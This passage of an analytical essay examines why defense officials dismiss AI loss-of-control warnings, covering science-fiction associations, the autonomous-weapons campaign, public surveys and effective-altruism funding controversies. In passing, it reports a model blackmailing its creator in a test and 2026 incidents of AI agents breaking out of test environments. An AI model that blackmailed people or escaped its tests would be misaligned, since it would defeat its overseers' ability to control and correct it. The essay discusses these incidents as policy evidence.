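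Listeners also associate a warning that resembles a film with fiction, so they consider it less likely from the start. In *Beyond Belief* (2024), written for the US Army War College, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras argued that fear of AI encourages denial as well. They found that advanced AI has eight of thirteen factors that make people more afraid of a risk, including novelty, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. In their account, people who hate the idea of a machine making lethal decisions persuade themselves that no machine will be good enough to make them. Hill and Gerras wanted the military to build such machines, but their point applies equally to people who find loss of control too horrible to take seriously.

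Ridicule affects what people say more than what they believe. An officer who thinks losing control of AI is possible may leave it out of a briefing for fear of being mocked for bringing up the Terminator. Colleagues then hear the warning mostly from outsiders, and it increasingly looks like an outsider's obsession. Confidential surveys like IST's can miss this effect.

### Whether a fictional origin discredits a claim

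Writers imagined dangerous machines long before anyone could build them. Hill and Gerras mention Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, about a society that banned complex machines for fear that they would supplant humankind. Novelists would have written such stories whether or not advanced AI was going to be dangerous. As evidence, the stories have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so *The Terminator* should neither raise nor lower a listener's odds that advanced AI will be dangerous.

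A skeptic can make a better argument from base rates. Most of what happens in science fiction never happens in real life, so a listener who knows only that a claim resembles a film can reasonably assign it a low probability. The resemblance loses its value as evidence once the listener hears the reasons for the claim and can judge those instead.

Films could also make warnings less reliable, if people who grew up watching killer robots on screen are quicker to see one in a laboratory result. If films doubled the rate of false alarms from the reticent official in the earlier illustration, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 5, and the listener's probability would rise to about 9 percent instead of 17. This discount is legitimate only if there is evidence that films cause false alarms, and it is far smaller than the outright dismissal that tends to follow the word "Skynet."

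Detailed scenarios raise a separate problem, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11 percent. People who judge the more detailed story to be more probable commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. This error can make vivid warnings more persuasive than they should be, and analysts are right to guard against it. But refuting one scenario does not rule out loss of control, which could happen in many ways and is therefore more probable than any one of them.

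*Slaughterbots*, a short film by advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons, illustrates the problem. They released it in November 2017, during United Nations meetings on such weapons. In the film, militaries build tiny drones that fly up to a person's head and detonate an explosive charge, and terrorists soon use them for mass killings. It drew more than two million views and dozens of news stories within weeks. Scharre replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security. He called the film "very much science fiction" and thought it worked very well as propaganda but failed as an argument, because its slick production hid its leaps of logic.

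The film's defenders answered Scharre point by point. In his response for CNAS (2018), he observed that people can agree on what a technology makes feasible and still disagree about what will happen, because they expect different reactions from governments and other institutions. His charge of science fiction was therefore a substantive disagreement about those reactions, and he did not doubt that someone could build a small lethal drone. The film was also about misuse, since its drones do what the terrorists want, so a verdict on it has little bearing on loss of control.

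The replies to Musk and *Slaughterbots* show how hard it is to present the argument in a form that this audience will accept. The Cipher Brief's columnist complained that Musk was intentionally vague about how the danger would arise. *Slaughterbots* was specific, and Scharre told its makers they had made science fiction. A speaker who describes a scenario seems to be telling a story, but leaving it out makes the speaker seem to have nothing to say. Test results avoid this problem because an official can examine what a model did without having to imagine anything.

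Even test results can reflect fiction. Ed Finn, who directs the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, pointed out in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI models learn from text that includes stories about AI, and argued that these stories shape what the models become. Anthropic has deliberately used this by training some models on stories about AI assistants that give sound advice in ethically difficult situations. A skeptic may be right that a model that blackmails its creator in a test is only acting out a familiar plot, but with access to real computers, such a model could do as much damage as one with motives of its own.

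### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Activists campaigning against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have already faced this association in front of diplomats and military lawyers. Their subject is narrower than loss of control, but it brings the same films to mind, and much of the audience is the same. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, interviewed leaders of the campaign and attended its main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She gave a shorter account in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014).

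The association with science fiction began to hurt the case against killer robots before any diplomat had heard it. Journalists were illustrating stories about military robots with the Terminator as early as 2007. When the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of scientists and philosophers founded in 2009, asked established disarmament groups for help, the groups refused because of the hype. They feared that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not start until April 2013, by Carpenter's count six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

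Those groups did not dispute the warning and later took it up, but expecting other people to laugh was enough to delay them. Small organizations have many reasons to decline a new cause, so other factors may have contributed, but campaigners themselves told Carpenter about their fear of ridicule. A think tank or congressional office could avoid the extinction-risk argument today for a similar reason, and nobody outside would know.

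In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries met experts in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *Robocop* in arguments on the floor. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, accused the campaign of relying on "pathos" and "hype." Nils Melzer of the Geneva Center for Security Policy opened his presentation with a picture from *Terminator 2* and said he would take an objective view and not demonize the weapons, which Carpenter took as a jab at the activists. Both men had serious legal and technical arguments, but by invoking the film they could first suggest that their opponents had none.

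Campaigners chose their words to suit the audience. In press releases they wrote "killer robots," which ordinary people understand. With governments and military lawyers they discussed "fully autonomous weapons," the legal duties of proportionality and distinction, and "meaningful human control." Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, defended the blunt name, arguing that people would have science fiction in mind even if nobody mentioned it, so it was better to bring it up and then move on to the real world. Scharre did the same on the podcast, telling listeners to imagine the humanoid robot from the film, then discard that image and think about self-driving cars instead.

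Carpenter's account makes the campaign look more disciplined about avoiding science fiction than it was. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, told her that its first press release had said they were not talking about the Terminator. Yet Carpenter also cites Wareham's article "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots," which Human Rights Watch published on 7 May 2014, days before the Geneva meeting. At least in public, campaigners were willing to use films to attract attention, and a delegate who read the newspapers would have seen them both invoke science fiction and distance themselves from it.

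The association with science fiction did not keep autonomous weapons off the agenda once the campaign existed. Governments agreed to a second meeting of experts, and the UN's High Representative for Disarmament, Angela Kane, said that states should outlaw the weapons. States had not done so by the end of 2017, when another round of UN meetings ended inconclusively. Military interest in the weapons would explain that result at least as well as embarrassment about their association with science fiction.

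### Surveys of the public

Researchers have tested whether science fiction changes what Americans think about autonomous weapons. Carpenter surveyed 1,000 people through the polling company YouGov in 2013 and reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that 55 percent opposed the weapons and 53 percent supported the campaign to ban them. She found that using the campaign's full name, which includes "killer robots", made no difference to its support.

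She and her colleague Kevin Young then published a fuller experimental analysis in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and summarized it for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterward. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's responses.

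Neither the name nor the reminder of films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. The exception was a small group of heavy viewers, who were more likely than others to oppose the weapons and opposed them more strongly when they had answered the questions about films first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Opponents more often said that killing requires human moral judgment, or that someone must be accountable for mistakes.

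This sample matches the 2013 survey's in size and design, and both reports may describe the same respondents, so it is safer to count them as one result. A sample of 1,000 is also too small to rule out modest effects. With about 500 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly six percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a smaller real effect. The finding about heavy viewers also needs caution, because researchers who look at several subgroups are more likely to find a difference that is due to chance.

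The experiment's main limitation for the extinction-risk argument is that Young and Carpenter sampled the general public, not officers or diplomats, and measured whether people opposed a weapon, not whether they believed a warning. Respondents were also anonymous, so they did not risk ridicule. The result does weaken the complaint that activists frighten the public by talking about killer robots. It also shows no sign that the name makes ordinary people dismiss the issue, though whether it has that effect on military officers is still unknown.

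Other studies suggest that the content of an argument matters more than its resemblance to a film. In a 2016 reply to Carpenter on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported that public support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. Watching science fiction also does not make people uniformly hostile to machines. In a 2020 University of Delaware survey of 1,900 US adults, 67 percent of frequent viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 percent of people who did not watch the genre. This correlation may arise because people who like technology choose to watch science fiction.

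Fiction can still change attitudes. Three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce trust in politics. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, 2024) concluded that scholars have cataloged stories about intelligent machines but know relatively little about whether these stories influence different publics.

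### Fiction inside the defense establishment

National security professionals have not dismissed everything that resembles a film, and one of the first American policies on computer security might have come later if they had. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and nearly starts a world war because he thinks he is playing a game.

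According to MEL Magazine, Reagan interrupted a White House meeting four days later to describe the film's plot to cabinet members, congressmen and defense experts, who tried not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* quotes Vessey's answer a week later, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Some NORAD computers were open to anyone who dialed the right telephone number, because officers wanted to work from home on weekends. In 1984 the administration issued a classified directive, NSDD-145, on the security of telecommunications and automated information systems.

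These accounts all rely on one book, *Dark Territory* by the journalist Fred Kaplan, so they do not independently confirm one another. The story has nevertheless become part of military education. The Modern War Institute's *Fred Kaplan Discusses Cyber Warfare Secrecy* reports that Kaplan told it to cadets and faculty at West Point.

FindLaw notes that a small group of scientists had worried about hacking since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and that American intelligence was already exploiting similar weaknesses in Russia and China. President Reagan did not know of the danger until he saw WarGames. He was able to raise the question even though others in the room smirked, and General Vessey's staff could answer it by examining existing computers. Officials cannot inspect a superintelligence in the same way, though they can ask whether today's models escape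 from their tests.

Reagan's advisers also acted on only part of the plot of *WarGames*. In the film, the machine itself becomes a danger because it controls the missiles and cannot distinguish a simulation from a war. The directive dealt with the security of computers and communications, the part of the story that the general could confirm.

*The Wrath of Khong*, a paper by Slaughter from the US Air Force's university, supports a similar distinction. It examined science fiction as a source of analogies for policy on war in space, and concluded that fiction often helps people explore imaginary wars and find new policy options. Unlike historical analogies, however, fiction did not help them evaluate the stakes of a decision or predict a policy's chances of success. By that standard, an official may reasonably use a story about AI takeover to find questions worth asking, but not to estimate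 how likely a takeover is.

### The charge in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column told readers that the claim that AI could escape human control and threaten human existence "probably strikes you as science-fiction hype." It then gave reasons to reconsider, including that at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. The column also quoted Vice President JD Vance, whom an interviewer had asked whether the government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI. Vance said he did not know, because if the United States paused, China might not. His hesitation came from the risk of falling behind rather than from any association with science fiction.

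There are few public examples of serving defense officials calling loss of control science fiction in these two years. Officials may have stopped believing this, or may say it only in private. Many in the profession take the danger seriously. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40 percent of practitioners saw at least a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

The phrase "science fiction" is common in the defense industry, often as part of a sales pitch. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026), a report on an Air Force conference, opens with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The words in the headline, however, came from Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, who was talking about directed-energy weapons that shoot down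 drones and wanted airmen to trust them. This audience has seen many once-fictional weapons get funded, so "science fiction" can mean to them that something has not arrived yet, which is a much weaker objection than saying it never will. According to TechSpot's *Former CIA chief says AI could begin directing battlefield weapons by 2030* (2026), a former head of the CIA predicted in October 2026 that militaries would have autonomous systems within four years, and the beginnings of "autonomous systems of autonomous systems."

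Some commentators now treat the resemblance as a reason to pay attention. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson proposed using science fiction as a guide, because no earlier invention had the potential to replace humans altogether. He imagined an advanced model going out of control and, at worst, escalating a cyberwar between the superpowers into a third world war. Finn's view has shifted in the same direction, though less far. In 2018 he argued in the New York Times that people worried too much about rogue machines, and Young and Carpenter wrote their summary in reply. In October 2026 he wrote about that summer's breakouts from test environments and called it an existential question whether this line of research could sideline humanity. He still regarded much of the talk around AI as a product of imagination and blamed the companies for presenting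 their own choices as inevitable.

After those breakouts, an official who calls the whole argument science fiction has to explain away events that have already happened.

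## Effective altruism, the FTX collapse and the question of who pays

An official who accepts that those breakouts happened may still distrust the people explaining what they mean. Many of these people work, or have worked, for organizations that depend on money from effective altruists. In 2023 journalists began tracing that money through Washington's security institutions, and by 2026 critics on both the left and the right were citing this funding to attack the movement.

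### The donors and their grants

Most of the money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They run the foundation Good Ventures and fund Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism that is now called Coefficient Giving.

Open Philanthropy's biggest early grant in this field funded the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The grant, awarded in January 2019, was $55 million over five years, according to *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Two further grants in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million.

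Open Philanthropy said on the same page that it thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It wanted to reach them through people they already trusted. Before making the grant, it asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about Jason Matheny, the center's first director, and concluded that they found him credible. Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. His founding staff included a former senior CIA officer, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, publicly announced it in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).

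In January 2022 Open Philanthropy put almost $2.9 million into a fellowship that gave people training, mentorship and a full-time placement in AI or biosecurity policy, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Its participants became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created", according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). By October 2023 current and former fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, in several Senate offices and on two congressional committees. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of such fellows, so a short-staffed office can get a technical adviser at no cost.

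Gifts to RAND began in April 2023, after Matheny became its chief executive. Open Philanthropy lists most of them on its site, including one in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Good Ventures lists others in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Listed by |
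|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launching the center | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Fellowship that became Horizon | January 2022 | $2.9 million | Training and placements | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
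| RAND | 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
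| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, China studies, graduate school, research fund | Good Ventures |

The seven gifts to RAND come to $46 million, and the donor left all of it to Matheny's discretion. Some of Politico's figures differ from the donor's. For example, Politico reported the biosecurity gift as $10 million, and it put CSET's 2021 funding at $42 million, while the donor's numbers for that funding add up to almost $47 million.

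Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, shows that Good Ventures gave $39.3 million of the $50 million in grants recorded for RAND between 2020 and 2024. The filings leave out RAND's government contracts, so Good Ventures' share of its whole budget is much smaller. Horizon's funding is harder to trace. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, but the largest 2024 donors in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* include the National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and Vanguard Charitable, with $3.4 million. Both pass on money from other donors, whom the filings do not name.

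### What the FTX collapse added

None of the grants in the table came from Sam Bankman-Fried. His separate operation, the FTX Future Fund, started in February 2022 and paid for work on AI risk, pandemics and other causes. Its staff resigned that November as FTX collapsed. A year later a jury convicted him of fraud. Politico reported that he stole as much as $10 billion from his customers.

Bankman-Fried's conviction made it easy for opponents of effective altruism to accuse the movement of bad faith. He had talked about protecting humanity while stealing from his customers, so they could suggest that others who talked that way might also have something to hide. Politico's October 2023 article was about Moskovitz's money, but it introduced effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried", so a hasty reader could easily conclude that stolen money had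 paid for the fellows in Congress.

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud is weak evidence about the honesty of researchers who never worked for him, and it has no bearing on whether AI systems will resist correction. A fairer criticism is that people who claim to be good at foreseeing rare disasters did not foresee one involving their own donor. Professional investors also missed the fraud, but they were not asking governments to act on their forecasts.

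Four years after FTX collapsed, critics of effective altruism still lead with the scandal, and the movement has given them new reasons to mention it. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) begins its case with Bankman-Fried and his 2012 lunch with William MacAskill, a founder of the movement. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reported an uproar after Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, hired Caroline Ellison, the convicted former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

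How far the scandal lowered belief in the extinction-risk argument is much harder to determine. Scribner (2026) wrote in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the conviction damaged the movement's reputation, and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the movement briefly faded from view. Both are reporters' judgments. Most of the evidence about policy staff is anecdotal. For example, Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Politico that effective altruists in Washington gave themselves away by using three initials, "like SBF".

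The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch effective altruism, cited a 2026 poll finding in The Economist that most people who know the movement's tenets support it (*The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, 2026). But people who learn a movement's tenets probably like it more than others do. A Politico poll from the same year, reported by Nolan and Forlini (2026) in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The FTX scandal evidently did not stop the public from worrying about AI, though nobody knows what the figure would have been without it. Measuring the scandal's effect on officials would take an experiment like Hovland and Weiss's, with FTX's money as the only difference between conditions.

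The association with FTX could also affect only people who knew about it. In January 2024, more than a year after the collapse, VentureBeat interviewed Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a large cybersecurity training company. He had heard of effective altruism but seemed to think it was an AI ethics organization. If specialists like him were only vaguely aware of the movement, many officers and analysts had probably not connected AI warnings with FTX. By late 2026, after weeks of attacks from the administration, far more of them must have known about the movement.

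### The press coverage of late 2023

Politico's reporter Brendan Bordelon did more than anyone to make this network known in Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported on Horizon's placements and Open Philanthropy's grants, and quoted named critics who accused the donors of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Muehlhauser sat on its board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. The critics argued that licenses for advanced AI, which some grantees favored, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

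Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that the proposed rules would cost the biggest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. This removes the motive of personal gain, but his causes would still have more money if Anthropic did well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said in June that he opposed licensing because it looked like picking winners, which also complicates the theory of a single shared agenda.

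Other critics objected to secrecy. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had emailed a licensing proposal to several people that April. He asked them to keep it off the public internet and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. RAND explained that the proposal was not final. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent.

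Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the program pursued no policy goals, did not choose which offices fellows joined and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But a document that Open Philanthropy updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the donor's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. Some of the fellows' work had little to do with extinction. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on policy related to a law that subsidizes chip factories.

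In December, Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* quoted the anonymous critics. One biosecurity researcher called the arrival of effective altruists "an epic infiltration". Another said that constant repetition had led Washington to assume existential risks were likely before anybody had shown that they existed. Two more said they had seen little or no evidence that AI would significantly raise the risk from biological weapons. Several wanted anonymity because effective altruist donors funded their organizations.

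An intelligence analyst would have trouble grading these sources, since nobody outside Politico can check who they are and most of what they offered was opinion. Their reason for staying anonymous is more informative, because if people who take a donor's money are afraid to criticize the donor, an official cannot treat the silence of other grantees as agreement. Their criticism is also evidence that the money had not changed their minds.

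Connell made a more specific allegation under her own name. She said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic biological risks to win Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that it had worked on large-scale biological threats before it received its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that the donor had not paid it to study existential risks. Both accounts could be true, because the center could have already been studying these threats and then emphasized them more to attract grants.

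Much of the rest of the December article concerned the lifestyles of young effective altruists, including their group houses and love affairs. These details don't affect whether the group's warnings are right, though they can make it look strange to a conservative profession. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, made the more serious point that technologists who disagreed had no comparable funding or organizations. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that before COVID, people had also called its pandemic work speculative. He wanted officials to weigh the arguments rather than dismiss them.

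Shortly after a campaigner lobbied him at a Capitol Hill screening, Representative Ted Lieu told Politico that he thought the people warning of existential threats believed what they said, but he was unsure whether they were right. He also wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition.

### The House Science Committee letter

On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Biden had told NIST to set up an AI Safety Institute, and the agency planned to pay outside groups for research.

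The lawmakers praised NIST's work on AI but warned that the state of AI safety research would make the agency's job harder. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*, they wrote that the field's findings are often "self-referential" and have not been improved by answering expert critics. They added that researchers disagree about the field's scope, categories and definitions, and that outside groups routinely "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". In footnotes, they cited the one-sentence 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and a RAND report on AI and biological risk that had not gone through academic peer review.

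The complaint about self-reference concerns independence, since ten papers that cite one another may rest on a single argument. The extinction statement is a less fair example, because its signatories presented it as an opinion rather than as research. But an official who had heard it quoted as if it settled the matter would have reason to share the lawmakers' irritation.

The rest of the letter was about procedure. NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it meant to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. It then didn't mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or a staff briefing on 11 December. The lawmakers asked NIST to explain the grant process and wanted recipients held to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

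The letter does not mention effective altruism or name the two groups, but the press made the connection. Politico reported in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* that RAND was one of them, citing an unnamed AI researcher and an unnamed policy professional at a large technology company. Both said the committee was worried about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the committee's chairman would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved. Nextgov covered the same letter without mentioning RAND or effective altruism, so its readers learned that the committee objected to weak research but not that it was reportedly worried about a donor.

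The lawmakers' stated reasons would apply no matter who paid, so they are disagreements on the merits. If Politico's sources were right, some of the staff behind the letter also had a donor in mind but did not mention it, though readers cannot confirm or rule this out from the text alone.

### Jason Matheny and RAND

Matheny's career ought to have protected him from suspicion among national security professionals. Besides running IARPA and CSET, he had been an assistant director of national intelligence, served on the National Security Commission on AI, and overseen policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Politico nevertheless described him as a "luminary in the effective altruist community". In September 2023 he had also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in how the company is governed.

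Matheny's influence made the association more newsworthy. RAND staff played a large part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, a few months after the first gifts from Open Philanthropy arrived. RAND responded that strict rules stop any funder from influencing its conclusions. It described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee" at Anthropic and said it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest. He left the trust by the end of the year. According to Politico, some of the scrutiny of the gifts came from inside RAND.

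Matheny's credentials did not protect him from the charge, but it is less clear that the charge made policymakers stop listening to him. The White House used RAND's work, and after Alstott and others testified in the Senate about existential risks, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The people who attacked the network by name in 2023 were mainly academics, biosecurity researchers and ethics watchdogs. Few had served in the armed forces or intelligence agencies, so their criticism is poor evidence of how people in those professions saw Matheny.

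Two people closer to the military spoke to VentureBeat a month after the letter, and both distanced themselves from the movement. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, said effective altruism and its pro-technology rival, effective accelerationism, were the assumptions of a small group and "not particularly helpful". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, said defense officials had been working on AI risks long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington and were not being duped. He also noted that his company, Gladstone AI, had taken no philanthropic money or venture capital. He evidently expected this to help his credibility, but the company sells AI training and testing to governments, so it has its own interest in the subject.

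### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The next round of criticism came from the right and concerned computer chips. In autumn 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had put fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the Defense and Commerce Departments, and the White House. One had worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. The newspaper implied that the fellow might have shaped the bill but had no direct evidence, and Banks's office did not answer its question. The implication was weak because national security hawks tend to favor limits on chip exports to China for their own reasons.

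Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. A person close to the institute said some fellows were skeptical of effective altruism. Several had published essays criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation. A program that existed only to spread the extinction-risk argument would probably not choose such people, and if it did, it would probably point to their views when attacked.

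In September 2026, after the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, officials at the Department of War began to attack effective altruism by name, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. This was the first time the leaders of a defense establishment had officially linked extinction-risk arguments to effective altruism. An officer or civil servant who repeated those arguments now risked sounding disloyal to the department, which is a stronger reason to keep quiet than the FTX collapse. Nolan and Forlini observed that public worry about AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, but members of the public do not face the same professional pressure.

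Among left-wing critics, Gyauch-Lewis argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth, and Jacobin accused the movement of increasingly funding itself. People worried about AI criticized it too. AI Frontiers, a publication about AI's risks, published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), which called on humanists to take over leadership of the cause.

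These critics cannot all be right about the movement's motives. The administration accuses effective altruists of trying to hold back American AI companies, while Williams thinks they are too close to those companies to stop them. The movement's finances give Williams's charge some support. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Stan reported that another $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving's causes depended on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Donors who depend on those listings would lose money if governments halted AI development, so greed alone would not lead them to exaggerate its dangers, though it might lead them to prefer mild rules or rules that burden rival companies more.

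### How much the funding should count

A donor can change a debate without changing anyone's opinion, by hiring people who already agree with it, training them and placing them where officials will meet them. An official who hears the same warning from a Senate aide, a RAND scientist and a Georgetown professor may count three independent sources, even though a single donor chose to support all three. Hanson's remark about money describes how the same effect excludes skeptics, who may be equally able but lack a salary that would let them take part. This is a good reason to give less weight to the number of people giving the warning.

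The funding behind the warning is not a reason to think it false. Someone who in 2023 dismissed the idea that AI models could break out of their tests, because of who funded the people worried about it, would have been wrong by the summer of 2026. The public learned of those incidents partly through the same funding network. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. But funding matters less for an investigation than for a prediction about 2050, because an investigator works from records that OpenAI and the victims can dispute.

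Officials can also look for results that a donor would not have wanted. Vermeer did his largely skeptical study of extinction at RAND, and Posard openly criticized effective altruism while working there. CSET told Politico that it had complete discretion over its research and that some of its researchers emphasized present harms. A few dissenters do not prove that the donors' money had no influence, but they are hard to explain if donors were buying conclusions.

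The critics have interests too. Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups were building their own Washington network in 2023 to draw attention to AI's effects on civil rights. Nick Frosst, who told VentureBeat that language models posed no existential threat and that effective altruism was a moral excuse for getting rich, had co-founded Cohere, a competitor of Anthropic. One of Politico's anonymous sources on RAND worked for a big technology company. An official who ignored everyone with a funder would have very few people to consult. Skaggs's demand for full disclosure fits the rules for American analysts better than a demand that the fellows leave.

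### Acts of distancing

Some people in the field have decided that being associated with effective altruism does them more harm than good. Roel Dobbe, a systems safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, told Politico in 2023 that he no longer wanted to describe his work as AI safety, because effective altruists had made it "a tainted word". He preferred "systems safety". Dobbe is one of the few people to have explained a change of label, and he was a critic of the movement who did not want to be mistaken for a member.

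The organizations' motives are less certain. The fellowship that began under Open Philanthropy's name became Horizon, which needed to be a separate legal entity to pay fellows directly. Open Philanthropy later became Coefficient Giving, a name that an official who had read the 2023 articles would not recognize. Neither change was necessarily related to FTX. Scribner noted that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei of Anthropic has identified as an effective altruist, although Time found that the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Torres, by contrast, counts Dario Amodei among the very first effective altruists.

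Playing down ties to effective altruism can backfire with people trained to ask where a source's money comes from. If a reporter later documents the ties, those people learn about both the ties and the attempt to play them down. Zwetsloot told Politico in 2023 that Horizon operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. Two years later, the Washington Examiner cited the original grant, the 2023 donation and the former jobs of a co-founder and a senior director as evidence that Horizon's ties to effective altruism "run deep".

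## The word doomer and its use in political disputes

Opponents can still call people doomers after they leave effective altruism or play down their ties to it. From October 2025, people in and around the Trump administration accused researchers and companies that stood in their way of being doomers or effective altruists. One of the most bitter of these disputes was not about extinction, though some of the others were.

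### What the word implies

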